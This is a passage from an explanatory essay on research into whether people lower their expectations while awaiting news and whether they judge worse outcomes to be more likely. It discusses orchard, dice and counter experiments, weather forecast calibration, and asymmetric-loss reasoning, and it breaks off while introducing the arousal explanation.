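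Drobner gave 200 students in Munich 15 puzzles like those in an IQ test and put them in groups of four. The students estimated their chances of ranking first, second, third and last in their group. Drobner then told half of them that they would find out their true rank by the end of the experiment, and told the other half that they wouldn't. Each student then learned whether they had scored higher or lower than one randomly chosen member of their group, and estimated their chances again.

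Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities, gives the amount by which the clue should change each student's estimate. For example, suppose a student thinks all four ranks are equally likely, so that her average expected rank is 2.5. She then learns that she beat someone. The top student would beat any of the other three, the second would beat two of them, the third would beat one and the last would beat nobody. Her chance of being first should therefore be

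1 ÷ (1 + 2/3 + 1/3 + 0) = 50%.

Her chances of being second, third and last become about 33%, 17% and zero. Her expected rank improves by 0.83, from 2.5 to 1.67. If she had lost the comparison, her expected rank should have worsened by the same amount.

Students generally changed their estimates too little. Drobner's results imply that if this student didn't expect to find out her rank, she would improve her estimate by about 0.60 after good news but worsen it by only about 0.38 after bad news. If she was about to find out, the changes would be 0.54 after good news and 0.58 after bad news. So students gave good news more weight than bad news when they didn't expect to learn their rank, but weighed the two about equally when they were about to learn it.

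This could explain how expectations fall without anyone becoming too pessimistic. People who had been playing down bad news may stop when the truth is near. Drobner's explanation is that people enjoy believing they are clever, but can't enjoy it for long if they will be proved wrong in a few minutes. If they had been bracing, they should have given bad news more weight than good news, but there was no clear sign that they did. However, Drobner measured how people reacted to a clue, not whether their expectations fell when they learned nothing. Drobner also cites an earlier experiment by Coutts, in which participants knew they would learn the truth and gave bad news more weight.

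The students who wouldn't find out their rank protected themselves in another way, by rating the test as more important for their studies and future work after good news than after bad news. Students who were about to find out showed no clear difference. Carroll and colleagues suggest that people waiting for a grade may do something similar by deciding that the exam doesn't matter much or by changing what they count as a good grade. Either could make a student feel better without changing her forecast.

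Drobner's result may be fragile. Batmanov and Grigoryeva (2023), in *Motivated Beliefs & Anticipation of Uncertainty Resolution*, reran the analysis and got the same numbers. But 87 of the 200 students had given some probability to a rank that their clue ruled out, such as last place after learning that they had beaten someone. Without these students, the gap between reactions to good and bad news among those who wouldn't find out their rank shrank by about half and was no longer statistically significant. Neither was the difference in how important the test seemed. Batmanov and Grigoryeva don't think this refutes the original finding, because dropping so many people makes any effect harder to detect. But the finding depends partly on people who may have misunderstood the task.

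A later experiment suggests that the prospect of learning the truth has this effect only when it is close. In Cordes, Friedrichsen and Schudy (2025), *Motivated Beliefs Under Delayed Uncertainty Resolution*, participants took a similar test and were to learn their true rank four weeks later. They still gave less weight to unfavourable clues than to favourable ones. This fits with people staying hopeful a month before an exam and becoming more realistic later, although it doesn't show when in those four weeks the change would come.

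### Whether expecting the worst helps

People may brace for bad news because they think it will help, whether or not it does, and they do seem to think so. Shepperd and McNulty (2002), in *The Affective Consequences of Expected and Unexpected Outcomes*, had 53 students read about someone who got either an A or a C on an exam, and rate how happy he would be from 1 to 7. They rated his happiness with a C at 3.5 if he had expected it, but at 1.9 if he had expected an A. When the researchers asked another 24 students to rank four outcomes of a pay review, all of them said it would feel worst to get a $1,000 raise after expecting $1,500, and better to get the same $1,000 after expecting it.

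To see how people actually feel, Shepperd and McNulty gave 90 students a home test for the invented TAA deficiency. They told some students that people at college were at high risk and that at least one person in the session would probably test positive. They told the others that a positive result was unlikely. Each student then opened an envelope containing good or bad news and rated their mood on a scale from 6 to 42.

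After bad news, students who had expected it averaged 23.3, compared with 20.1 for those it surprised. After good news, students who had expected the worst averaged 36.1, compared with 32.7 for those who had expected to be fine. Students who had expected the worst therefore averaged about three points higher after either result. With expectations the same, students averaged about 13 points higher after good news than after bad.

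This is better evidence than the correlations in the exam studies, because the experimenters created the expectations. But they did so by giving students a reason to expect bad news, which is different from choosing to expect it. Students in the high-risk group may also have found the diagnosis less alarming because they thought many of their classmates had it. The students also rated their mood right after opening the envelope, when a surprise would presumably affect it most.

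Timing may also explain why Golub and colleagues found no such relief. They measured feelings a day after the outcome, whereas the students in *The costs of optimism and the benefits of pessimism* rated theirs immediately after seeing their scores. If relief fades that quickly, as it did for the chemistry students, bracing is usually not worth it, since someone can spend weeks expecting a bad diagnosis and then feel only slightly better for a few hours after hearing it.

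Feeling awful in advance may be even less useful than expecting a bad result. In *Ready for the Worst?*, Kalokerinos, Moeck and colleagues (2022) followed 101 first-year psychology students in Belgium as they received the results of their first university exams. The results would help determine whether many of them could stay at university, and 79% had failed at least one exam. The students rated their feelings about their grades ten times a day for nine days, and 95 did so again five months later.

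Students whose distress had risen more before the results felt worse after seeing them and also felt worse about them five months later. This held after the researchers adjusted for how many exams the students had passed, how neurotic they were and how much the grades mattered to them. It also held when the researchers adjusted for how many exams the students had expected to pass, so the link wasn't just due to low expectations.

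These students may have been upset beforehand for reasons that the researchers didn't measure. The link with feelings right after the results also depended on which emotions the researchers counted as distress, and it was significant in 62% of the combinations they tried. In a second study, 73 people learned in the morning that they would have to give a speech and do mental arithmetic in front of judges that afternoon. Across the two studies, people who were more distressed in advance felt either worse afterwards or about the same as everyone else.

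## Are worse outcomes judged more likely when the evidence is the same?

Many things can lower people's expectations while they wait for news, so it's hard to tell how much of the drop is due to how bad the news might be. Experimenters can test more directly for a severity effect (judging an outcome more likely because it is worse) by removing the wait and changing only how bad the outcome is.

Adam Harris, a psychologist at University College London, helped run most of the experiments that vary how bad an outcome is while keeping the evidence the same. These experiments usually show that people judge worse outcomes slightly more likely, and this severity effect sometimes brings their estimates closer to the truth.

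### Poisonous apples and sour ones

In *Estimating the probability of negative events*, Harris, Corner and Hahn (2009) told people about a farmer who had just bought an orchard with more than 1,000 apple trees. A picture showed the orchard as a grid of 2,236 cells. Grey cells stood for trees with delicious apples and yellow cells for trees with bad ones. Nobody in the story could tell the apples apart without tasting them.

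Some participants, chosen at random, were told that the bad apples were merely sour. The others were told that a pesticide had made the bad apples fatally poisonous, and that the farmer's young daughter often picked apples in the orchard despite his warnings. Everyone estimated the chance that an apple the daughter picked at random would be bad.

The right answer is the share of yellow cells, but counting more than 2,000 cells takes a long time, so people had to judge by eye. This leaves more room for bias than there is in card games where people learn the exact share of marked cards.

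Each person saw three grids. Yellow cells made up less than 5% of one, about half of another and more than 90% of the third. For each grid, the 40 people who read about poisonous apples gave higher estimates on average than the 33 who read about sour ones. The researchers got the same result when they repeated the experiment with 100 new people.

In both experiments, only the poison story mentioned a pesticide and a worried father, so the stories differed in more than the apples. The researchers ran a third version with 227 people, in which both stories had a pesticide and the father also worried about sour apples. They also changed the colours and used grids with about 20%, 50% and 80% bad trees. People still gave higher estimates for poisonous apples than for sour ones.

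Whether the poison made people less accurate depended on how many of the grid's cells were yellow. When fewer than 5% were yellow, people judging sour apples already estimated about 13%, so the even higher estimates for poison were further off. When about half were yellow, the estimates for sour apples were about right and the estimates for poison were too high. But when more than 90% were yellow, the estimates for sour apples were too low, and the estimates for poison were more accurate.

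This makes it unlikely that people just looked more carefully when a child's life was at stake, because a closer look at a grid with very few yellow cells should have lowered the estimate.

### Whether the farmer can do anything

Harris also tried a story about a British bomber that was running out of fuel and had to drop its bomb. The picture showed a river running through land that was either a densely populated city or empty fields. The bomb would explode only if it fell on the land. Destroying a city is much worse than poisoning one child, but in two experiments, with 61 and 110 people, Harris found no sign that people thought the bomb was more likely to hit the land when it was a city.

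One difference is that the farmer could still protect his daughter, while the pilot had no decision left to make. To test whether this mattered, Harris, Corner and Hahn reused the orchard story with 192 people, all of whom read that the apples were poisonous. Some read that the farmer had already done everything he could to keep his daughter safe. The others read that he was considering an electric fence, which carried a small risk of hurting her, and wanted their estimate to help him decide.

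People gave higher estimates when the farmer could still act, except for the grid that was almost entirely yellow. When he couldn't, their estimates were about the same as the estimates for sour apples in the earlier experiments. The child was in the same danger in both versions, so if horror at the thought of her being poisoned had raised the estimates, it should have done so in both. The researchers think people were instead allowing for asymmetric loss, because underestimating could lead to the girl's death, while overestimating would probably cost the farmer the price of a fence.

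They found a similar pattern with 205 people and a story about debris falling from military training flights. When the air force wanted the estimate to help it choose a training site, people thought debris was more likely to hit the land if it was a crowded town than if it was a wasteland. When the air force had no other site to choose, the severity of a hit made no clear difference to their estimates.

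However, although the severity effect was significant in only one of the two cases, it wasn't significantly larger in the first than in the second. The average estimates fit the predicted pattern, but this is weaker evidence for the importance of control than the fence experiment. The bomber experiments don't add much either, because they had so few participants that they could easily have missed an effect as small as the one in the orchard.

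### Dice and a falling container

Later experiments found that people judged worse outcomes more likely in situations where nobody had any obvious control. In one 2017 experiment by Harris and colleagues, 389 people in the United States each judged two imaginary situations online.

In the first version, participants imagined finding $100 in the street and picking it up just before a rich, rude stranger could. The stranger then proposed that they roll a die four times and hand over the money if they got at least two sixes. In the neutral version, a companion asked them to roll a die four times. Both groups estimated the chance of getting at least two sixes.

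In the other situation, a container was about to fall at a random spot on a map crossed by underground streams. In the severe version, it held toxic chemicals that would kill thousands of people in a city if they reached the drinking water. In the neutral version, it held harmless organic material that would change the water's taste very slightly.

People gave higher estimates in the severe versions, and the size of the effect didn't clearly differ between the dice and the container. A statistical model that included severity was 13 times more likely than one that left it out. For some participants, a student called Alex stood to lose the $100 instead of them, and the city in danger was somewhere in Europe instead of their own, but this made no clear difference. If people were generally optimistic about their own future, they should have given lower estimates when they or their own city were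 in danger.

One weakness of the dice result is that the neutral version leaves out the stranger and the bet. Only the neutral version calls the die "regular", so a suspicious person reading the other one might have wondered whether the stranger knew something about the die. The two container stories match more closely.

Like the bomb, the container falls at random and nobody can steer it. Perhaps participants imagined that someone could still warn the city, or perhaps control matters less than the orchard experiments suggested. The container experiment also had several times as many participants, so it was more likely to detect a small effect.

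(The researchers adapted the dice game from a 2010 study by Vosgerau, who explained such results by arousal. According to FORRT's *How prevalent is wishful thinking*, an entry in a database of replications, the one recorded attempt to replicate that study failed.)

### Five pounds and a bag of counters

People might respond differently if they could really lose something. Harris and colleagues therefore approached 200 people on their university campus with a bag of six counters, one of them red. A player would draw four times, putting the counter back after each draw.

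Some participants held a £5 note while they listened to the rules, and learned that they would have to return it if they drew the red counter at least once. Others heard about the same game for £5 but knew that someone else would play it. The rest heard about the game with no money at stake, either as the player or as an onlooker. Everyone estimated the chance of drawing red at least once.

People put the chance of drawing red at 45.7% on average when red meant losing £5, and at 37.2% when it meant nothing. The gap didn't depend on who was playing, so people who might lose the money themselves weren't clearly more pessimistic than people thinking about another player.

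This may be because the money didn't feel like theirs. The players said a red counter would affect them no more than the onlookers did. Many winners tried to hand back the £5 and were surprised that they could keep it.

### When the higher estimate is the better one

The dice and the counters have exact answers, so it's possible to check whether severity made people less accurate.

The chance of rolling no sixes in four throws is (5/6)⁴, or 48.2%. The chance of rolling exactly one is 4 × (1/6) × (5/6)³, or 38.6%, because the six could come on any of the four throws. That leaves

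100% − 48.2% − 38.6% = 13.2%

for at least two sixes. The average estimate was about 23%, so people were already nearly ten points too high. The threat of losing $100 probably made this error worse.

With the counters, the chance of drawing red at least once is

1 − (5/6)⁴ = 51.8%.

The group facing a loss estimated 45.7% on average, six points too low, while the other group's average of 37.2% was nearly 15 points too low. The prospect of losing money therefore moved the average estimate closer to the truth. Someone who saw only the first group's estimates might call them a little too optimistic, although the possible loss had raised them.

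A severity effect doesn't show which group's estimates are closer to the truth. People often overestimate small probabilities and underestimate large ones, so raising their estimates tends to make them less accurate for small probabilities and more accurate for large ones.

The more accurate average also doesn't mean that individuals became much more accurate. Answers varied so widely that a typical person facing a loss was still off by about 26 points, compared with about 27 points for a typical person who wasn't. (These are root-mean-square errors, which give large mistakes extra weight.)

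### When the money felt real

In a follow-up, Harris and colleagues tried harder to convince players that the £5 was theirs. Each player opened an envelope with a £5 note inside and read that it now belonged to them, unless they lost it in the game. The form added that the experimenter didn't know about the money. The researchers analysed the answers of 189 people who had understood who would play and who could lose.

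This time, people didn't judge red more likely overall when drawing it would cost £5. But when money was at stake, players thought red was more likely than onlookers did. The two groups didn't differ significantly when no money was at stake.

This could mean that people become more pessimistic once a loss is really their own. That would fit the billing experiments, in which needy students expected the bill for themselves more than for a friend. But the difference between players and onlookers only just reached statistical significance, and there was no such difference in the first £5 experiment. The results differed mainly because onlookers in the follow-up gave higher estimates when no money was involved, for no obvious reason.

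The researchers have no explanation for this either. When they analysed both experiments together, they found no significant difference between the two, so they think chance is the simplest explanation. If they are right, the follow-up is weak evidence for a special fear of personal loss, and the original 8.5-point severity effect also looks less certain.

### Whether losses seem likelier than gains

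The experiments so far compare something bad with something neutral. *Losses loom more likely than gains* (Bilgin, 2012) instead compares losses with gains in five experiments.

Many people refuse to bet $100 on a coin toss, even though they are as likely to win as to lose. The usual explanation is that people mind losing $100 more than they enjoy winning $100, which is called loss aversion. Bilgin suggests that losing may also seem more likely. If a coin toss felt like a 55% chance of losing and a 45% chance of winning, the bet would seem to lose $10 on average, and even someone without loss aversion would turn it down.

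Bilgin proposes that losses seem more likely because they attract attention, which makes them easier to imagine. In the experiments, imagining the outcome affected how willing people said they would be to take an even bet, apparently partly by changing how likely the outcome seemed.

The same explanation could apply to the orchard, since a child biting into a poisoned apple is easier to picture than a child making a face at a sour one. But it doesn't easily explain the fence experiment, where everyone could picture the same poisoned child and estimates still depended on whether the farmer could act. Perhaps people imagined her death more vividly when they thought they could prevent it, but that would need to be tested separately.

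A gap between losses and gains could also arise because people play down gains, and not because they exaggerate losses.

Lench, Smallman and colleagues (2014) argue the opposite in *Motivated perception of probabilistic information*, that people tend to think good outcomes are likelier than bad ones. They add that giving people probabilities doesn't necessarily prevent this, because people may perceive the same figures differently when they want to reach a particular conclusion. Krizan and Windschitl found practically no effect in either direction when they pooled probability estimates from games of chance. So it's too early to say that losses generally seem likelier than gains.

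Harris also looked for a counterpart to the severity effect with good outcomes. In four experiments with emotionally rich stories, people didn't judge an outcome more likely when it was made wonderful. If that's right, the poisoned-apple result isn't just an example of any strong feeling about an outcome making it seem more likely.

### What weather forecasters do

Almost everyone in these experiments was a student or an internet volunteer, and none estimated risks for a living. The most recent large test, reported in *Severity influences categorical likelihood communications* (Liefgreen, Jenkins and colleagues, 2024), consisted of two studies of 363 weather professionals in Southeast Asia, who do estimate risks for a living. The researchers published their hypotheses in advance.

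These forecasters issue warnings on a grid with four rows for likelihood, from "very low" to "high", and four columns for severity. In the studies, they read about a possible effect of heavy rain or flooding and its chance of happening, such as 60–80%, then ticked a cell. They could use the columns to show an event's severity without exaggerating its likelihood. Even so, they tended to choose a higher likelihood row for severe events than for minor ones with the same numerical chance.

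The results differed between countries, though. In the pilot study, the effect appeared among forecasters in the Philippines but not in Indonesia. In the main study, which added Malaysia and Vietnam, it appeared among forecasters in Indonesia and Vietnam but not in Malaysia or the Philippines.

Two things may explain why Indonesia and the Philippines swapped places. In the pilot, the Indonesian forecasters saw less difference in severity between the events, so they had less to react to. In the main study, someone accidentally included the research questions in the recruitment email for the Philippines, which may have put forecasters there on their guard.

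The researchers checked whether differences in perceived severity could explain the pilot results by looking at the severity column each forecaster had chosen. In both Indonesia and the Philippines, forecasters tended to give higher likelihood ratings to events they rated as more severe, and the link didn't clearly differ between the two countries. It also appeared in all four countries in the main study. This suggests that the Indonesian forecasters in the pilot did respond to severity as they saw it. But the link is only a correlation, and it could partly reflect how people use the grid, since a cautious forecaster might tick a cell closer to the most alarming corner, which raises both ratings.

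Liefgreen and colleagues then had the forecasters read warnings and convert them back into percentages. Overall, the forecasters gave higher percentages to severe events than to minor ones in the same likelihood row, although again not in the Philippines. The two effects could therefore add up. A forecaster who starts with a 40% chance of a deadly flood may choose a row that is a little too high, and a reader may then take that row to mean a higher percentage than they would for a minor event.

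The same thing happens when a probability is described in words. In an earlier study that Liefgreen and colleagues describe, people read that a rise in sea level was "unlikely, perhaps very unlikely". They took this to mean a higher probability if the rise would make an island disappear than if high cliffs protected the island.

Most of the forecasters didn't think they raised the likelihood row for severe events. When the researchers showed them a minor event and a severe one with the same low chance, between 68% and 83% in each country preferred to keep both in the same row. How often they said they would raise the row for severe events wasn't clearly related to how often they had done so. They may have been unaware of doing this, but the researchers didn't design the study mainly to test that.

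The forecasters could see the numerical chance when they chose a row, so they didn't necessarily believe that severe events were likelier. They may also have judged the chance against how often such events normally happen. A 40% chance is high for a deadly flood but low for wet streets. Liefgreen and colleagues mention unpublished work in which the effect remained when only the event's consequences changed, which makes this explanation less likely.

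### How large the effect is

The statistics imply that poison raised the average estimate by about five percentage points in the first orchard experiment, and it raised it by about three in the two repeats. Severity added roughly five points in the dice and container experiment and 8.5 points in the first £5 game. So people who would give a neutral outcome a 30% chance might give a terrible one a chance of between 33% and 39%.

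These differences are small compared with how much people's estimates vary anyway. In the first £5 game, which had the largest gap, a randomly chosen person facing a loss would give a higher estimate than a randomly chosen person with no money at stake only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if the possible loss had no effect.

The effect has appeared in several experiments with different stories, so it probably isn't a fluke of one grid. But both repeats of the orchard experiment barely reached statistical significance, and the second £5 game didn't show the effect overall. Harris worked on nearly all the experiments that control the evidence this tightly, so repetitions by other researchers would be especially useful.

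The outcomes people judged were also either terrible or real, but not both. On a badness scale from 1 to 7, people rated the imaginary poisoning of a city's water 6.6, but they rated drawing the red counter with real money (£5) at stake only 3.9. The invented TAA deficiency comes closest to combining the two, because participants believed their own health was in danger. However, they were also waiting for a result, which can raise estimates too.

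These experiments also provide little evidence about very unlikely disasters. The rarest outcome with a known probability was a bad apple in a grid with just under 5% yellow cells. If severity always added five percentage points, a 30% estimate would rise modestly to 35%, but a 1% estimate would rise to 6%. None of the experiments tested whether severity adds that much when the evidence supports an estimate of 1%.

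## Is overstating a danger an error or a response to unequal costs?

In *From Subjective Probabilities to Decision Weights*, the psychologist Elke Weber (1994) argues that judging a worse outcome to be likelier often reflects the consequences of being wrong, and needn't come from errors in perception or reasoning. For example, someone who thinks a poisoned apple is likelier than a sour one, after seeing the same picture of trees, seems to be making a mistake but may be responding to those consequences.

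Suppose a doctor tells a patient that there is a "slight chance" of skin cancer, and the patient has to turn this into a number. The patient has a reason to lean towards a high number, because guessing too low could mean skipping check-ups and dying, while guessing too high means some unnecessary check-ups and relief when the danger turns out to be smaller. Harris and colleagues used the same asymmetric loss to explain the orchard results, and they conclude that the badness of an outcome doesn't intrinsically bias people's estimates of its probability.

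If this is right, people should give lower estimates when overestimating costs more. Weber describes a 1979 experiment by Birnbaum and Stegner in which people saw several valuations of a used car and judged its true value, as the agent of either the buyer or the seller. Buyers' agents gave more weight to the low valuations and sellers' agents to the high ones. To show how this works, Weber imagines a Volvo that a mechanic values at $2,300 and an uncle at $1,800. Someone who gives the mechanic's opinion 70% of the weight would arrive at $2,150. A buyer might then move down by a quarter of the $500 disagreement, to $2,025, and a seller might move up to $2,275. (A buyer's agent may also just want the car to be cheap, which would be closer to wishful thinking than to caution.)

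### The cheapest number to report

How far someone should shift an estimate depends on how unsure they are as well as on the costs of error. Suppose a flood planner thinks the chance of a flood this year could be anywhere from 0 to 20%, with every value equally plausible, and must give a single estimate. An estimate that is too low costs c_u per percentage point, and one that is too high costs c_o per percentage point.

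Imagine the planner starting at zero and raising the number in tiny steps. A step saves c_u per point if the true chance is higher than the number, and adds c_o per point if it is lower. Let q be the probability that the true chance is lower than the number. The planner should keep going until the expected saving equals the expected cost:

c_u × (1 − q) = c_o × q

which gives

q = c_u ÷ (c_u + c_o).

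Statisticians call the resulting number the q quantile of the planner's uncertainty. If underestimating and overestimating are equally bad, q is a half and the planner should write 10%, the middle of the range. If underestimating is four times as bad, q is four fifths and the planner should write 16%, because four fifths of the range lies below 16%.

If each point of underestimate costs 4 and each point of overestimate costs 1, writing 10% costs 12.5 on average and writing 16% costs 8. Writing 20% would rule out an underestimate, but it costs 10 on average, so a planner can also be too cautious. Christoffersen and Diebold (1994) note in *Optimal Prediction Under Asymmetric Loss* that such problems come up routinely in many fields, and they work out the best prediction for more general kinds of cost.

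If the planner knew that the chance was exactly 10%, the unequal costs would be irrelevant, because any other number would be wrong. So if people are responding to unequal costs, the severity effect should be largest when they are unsure of the probability and disappear when they know it. This fits the card games, where people could work out the probability from the deck and hope or dread barely changed their estimates. The falling container of toxic chemicals is harder to explain, because nobody in the story could use the higher estimates. Perhaps people lean towards the safer error out of habit, even when it protects no one.

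### Keeping the number and changing the decision

A planner who thinks every chance of a flood from 0 to 20% is equally plausible should expect a flood in about 10% of such cases, and should bet at those odds. The planner's probability of a flood is therefore about 10%, even if writing down 16% minimizes the expected loss.

The usual approach in decision theory is to report 10% and take severity into account when deciding what to do. Stephenson (2025) describes the version that weather researchers use in *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*. Protection costs C, and an unprotected person loses L if the event happens. If its probability is p, doing nothing costs p × L on average, so protection is worth buying when

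p × L > C, or p > C ÷ L.

If sandbags cost 1 and a flood would cost 50, the threshold for buying them is a flood probability of 1 ÷ 50, or 2%. At a probability of 10%, doing nothing would cost 5 on average, so the planner should buy the sandbags. If a flood would cost only 5, the threshold would be 20%, and the planner shouldn't buy them at the same 10% probability.

The planner's uncertainty about the chance doesn't matter for this decision. A chance that could be anywhere from 0 to 20% leads to the same average loss as a known chance of 10%, so the planner doesn't need to add a safety margin to the estimate.

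Someone who cares more about avoiding ruin than about the average loss can protect themselves more often. In Stephenson's example, a forecaster makes 30 daily forecasts of a hazard, such as freezing weather, that happens on average one day in 30. Protection costs a tenth of the loss it prevents. To minimize the average loss, the forecaster should accept false alarms on about 8% of the safe days. To limit the damage in an unusually bad month, the best rate is about 23%. Under Stephenson's assumptions, the higher rate raises the share of freezing days with a warning from just under half to about three quarters. The forecaster can do this by warning at a lower probability, without overstating the probability itself.

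### Counting severity twice

Inflating a probability causes trouble when someone else then weighs it against the severity of the outcome. Suppose the chance of a flood is between 0 and 3%, averaging 1.5%, and a flood would cost the town 50. Doing nothing would cost 0.75 on average and sandbags would cost 1, so the town should not buy them.

But an adviser who treats underestimates as four times as bad as overestimates would report 2.4%. The town multiplies this by 50, gets an average loss of 1.2 and buys the sandbags. The adviser has already allowed for the flood's severity and the town allows for it again, so the town acts as if a flood would cost 80 instead of 50.

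Reporting 16% instead of 10% wouldn't have changed this town's decision, since both are far above 2%. But a public forecast has many users. A household that would lose only 8 in a flood has a threshold of 12.5%, so it would pay for protection that isn't worth the price if it relied on the inflated number. This is why Liefgreen and colleagues think that, ideally, forecasts should be perfectly calibrated and people should combine them with their own thresholds.

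They add, however, that perfect calibration is probably unrealistic, and that leaning towards the safer error is a rational response to uncertainty about a probability. The public may also underestimate how bad an event would be, in which case a higher number could get more people to act appropriately. But if people already take severity into account, a higher number adds the forecaster's caution to their own. This applies to public warnings about AI as much as to flood warnings.

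An audience could avoid counting severity twice by discounting warnings about severe events, but even experts don't seem to do this. The Southeast Asian weather forecasters tended to exaggerate the likelihood of severe events in their own warnings, but didn't correct for such exaggeration when they read warnings.

### Whether forecasters are responding to costs

A warning's colour on the grid depends on both likelihood and severity, so the forecasters could get a more alarming colour by choosing a higher likelihood category. Further analysis by Liefgreen and colleagues suggests that this wasn't the main reason they chose higher categories. Experience with the grid or with this kind of warning made no clear difference to the effect.

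In the main study, some scenarios involved two warnings, one three days before the event and one a day before. In Indonesia and Vietnam, forecasters chose a higher likelihood category for the second warning if the first had concerned a severe event than if it had not, even though the event and its stated chance were by then the same in both cases. This may be reasonable, because a forecast from two days earlier can still be informative. But it could also mean that an exaggerated early warning continues to affect later ones after the danger has eased.

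These results fit the idea that forecasters are allowing for unequal costs, but they don't show that this is the reason for the inflated likelihoods. A better test would be to check whether forecasters inflate likelihoods more when they are less sure of them, but Liefgreen and colleagues leave that to future research. They also point out that a red warning can be so expensive and disruptive that forecasters may prefer to understate the likelihood of an event that would require one.

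### Forecasts of rain

Researchers can check forecasts of ordinary rain against the weather. In *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts*, Bickel and Kim (2008) collected about 169,000 forecasts for 42 places from the website of The Weather Channel, an American broadcaster. The forecasts ran from November 2004 to January 2006.

The Weather Channel gave a 20% chance of rain later the same day 4,930 times, and it rained only 5.5% of those times. Forecasts between 40% and 90% were about right, so the exaggeration was mostly at the low end. Same-day forecasts averaged 23%, while it rained 18% of the time.

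This could be costly for someone who took the forecasts at face value. Suppose protection costs 1 and getting caught in the rain costs 10, a ratio that Stephenson considers typical for users of weather warnings. The threshold is 10%, so this person would protect themselves at every 20% forecast, which would cost 100 over a hundred such forecasts. Ignoring them would cost about 55, because it would rain only five or six times.

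The statistician Nate Silver thinks the exaggeration was deliberate. In an article quoted in *the weatherman is not a moron* (Curry, 2012), he explains that people don't mind if forecast rain never comes, but blame the forecaster when unexpected rain ruins their picnic. Econlib reproduces a passage from Silver's book in which Bruce Rose of The Weather Channel says that if the forecast were unbiased, "we'd probably be in trouble."

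If a broadcaster overstates the chance of rain because missed rain brings more complaints than a false alarm, this is asymmetric loss, but the losses that matter are the broadcaster's, not the audience's. A broadcaster that wants to help people plan picnics may choose a different number.

Bickel and Kim also worked closely with Rose, but they suggest a different cause. The Weather Channel's forecasters changed the description of the weather, for example from "partly cloudy" to "isolated thunder", and a computer adjusted the chance of rain to match. The software counted any chance up to 29% as a dry forecast and seems to have treated all such chances as nearly equivalent. A forecaster could therefore have produced a 20% chance of rain where 5% was right without meaning to exaggerate.

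Both explanations could be partly true. The Weather Channel did choose some numbers with its audience in mind. It avoided forecasts of 50% because it thought people would take them to mean that it didn't know, according to *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers* (Bickel, Floehr and Kim, 2011).

Their larger study of almost 13 million forecasts from three providers between 2008 and 2010 found much less exaggeration. In the warmer half of the year, the chance of rain in The Weather Channel's next-day forecasts averaged 22.5%, and it rained 21.8% of the time. Some of its longer-range forecasts were too low on average, as were those of the government's National Weather Service.

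When The Weather Channel forecast a 20% chance of rain one to nine days ahead, it rained 17% of the time in the Southeast and 14% of the time in the East North Central region (Iowa, Michigan, Minnesota and Wisconsin), according to the study's regional tables. These figures aren't directly comparable with the earlier 5.5%, which was for same-day forecasts.

Other commercial forecasters have made the opposite error. Brooks, Witt and Eilts (1997), in *Verification of Public Weather Forecasts Available Via the Media*, found that two media outlets in Oklahoma City predicted too little rain. When these outlets gave a 0% chance, it rained about 12% of the time. This is evidence against the idea that viewers' complaints generally lead broadcasters to overstate the chance of rain.

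### What a slight chance of cancer means

Severity can have more influence when people have to interpret a probability that someone else has put into words. Weber reports that people take "likely" to mean anything from 50% to 99%, most often around 80%. They also consider how common the event is, so they take "likely" to mean a higher probability for rain in London than in Cairo.

In 1990, Weber and Hilton tested whether severity affects these interpretations too. They asked people what probability "slight chance" meant when it referred to skin cancer and to an upset stomach. Most people gave a higher number for the upset stomach, but upset stomachs are also much more common. Among people who thought they were equally likely to get either condition, the number was higher for skin cancer, the more severe condition.

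Harris and Corner later addressed this problem in their study of the island and the rising sea by keeping the event the same and changing only its consequences. Since the sea rose by the same amount in both versions, the base rate of such a rise couldn't explain why people gave a higher number when the island would disappear.

Unequal costs could explain why people lean towards a higher number here, but so could tact. Liefgreen and colleagues mention earlier findings that people sometimes choose a milder expression to soften bad news they give in person. A patient who knows this might hear "a slight chance of cancer" and reasonably suspect that the doctor means more than that. The higher number would then correct for the doctor's tact.

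High estimates of good outcomes are harder to explain this way. Weber cites a 1991 study by Cohen and Wallsten in which people also took probability words to mean higher numbers when the outcome was better. Weber attributes this to the costs of being too pessimistic about something good, since confidence may help to bring it about. But a theory that allows for higher estimates of both good and bad outcomes is hard to test unless someone works out the costs in advance.

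Giving probabilities as numbers may weaken one of the reasons forecasters have to exaggerate. *When unlikely outcomes occur* reports that forecasters can lose credibility when something they called "unlikely" happens, even though people commonly take the word to mean a chance of about one in five. The loss was smallest when the forecaster had given a number, so a forecaster who says "20%" has less reason to overstate a low probability than one who says "unlikely".

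Words for low probabilities can also make a danger sound less credible. *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* suggests that terms such as "unlikely", which the United Nations' climate panel prescribes for low probabilities, may unintentionally lead people to doubt the evidence behind a forecast.

### The smoke detector

Some psychologists think natural selection has given people a tendency to make the less harmful of two possible mistakes. Martie Haselton and David Buss call this error management. The psychiatrist Randolph Nesse applies a similar argument, which he calls the smoke-detector principle, to anxiety. People put up with a smoke detector that goes off when they burn toast, because a less sensitive one might miss a fire that could kill them.

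Suppose an animal uses 1 unit of energy to run from a rustle in the grass, and loses the equivalent of 100 units if it stays put and the rustle is a predator. It should run whenever the chance of a predator is above 1%. When the chance is only just above that, about 99 out of 100 runs will be false alarms, but the animal will still do better than one that waits to be sure.

This is the same calculation as for the sandbags, and it justifies running but not believing that a predator is probably there. A smoke detector has no beliefs about fires, but its makers set it to go off at a low level of smoke. Natural selection could likewise have made animals quick to run without making them overestimate the danger.

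A defender of the evolutionary argument could reply that natural selection can only modify existing brains. If people run only when they feel that danger is likely, exaggerating the danger may be the easiest way to make them run. But people use the same belief for more than one decision. Someone who overestimates the chance of a predator may run at the right moments, but may also give up a hunting ground that was worth the risk. A lower threshold for running would avoid this second mistake, so the argument for biased beliefs depends on showing that evolution couldn't easily have lowered the threshold without biasing the belief.

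## Does being aroused or afraid raise the probability people give?

A frightened person may feel their heart pounding and conclude that danger is close. This would be misattribution of arousal, which means taking bodily excitement from one cause as a sign of something else. The idea grew out of work by Schachter and Singer, who argued in 1962 that arousal feels much the same in different emotions, so people look to their surroundings to work out what they are feeling. In a 1974 study, Dutton and Aron had a female research assistant approach men on an unstable bridge. According to the psychology blog Everyday Psych, the men seem to have mistaken their fear of the bridge for attraction to the assistant. Shepperd and colleagues used the same idea in their coffee experiment, where students who could blame caffeine for their nerves didn't lower their predictions.

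### Excitement as a sign of likelihood

Vosgerau (2010) applied this idea to probability. Suppose a soccer fan is about to watch her team play a final. She cares about the result, so thinking about it excites her. When someone asks how likely her team is to win, she mistakes this excitement for a feeling that a win is likely, so she gives a higher probability than a spectator who doesn't care.

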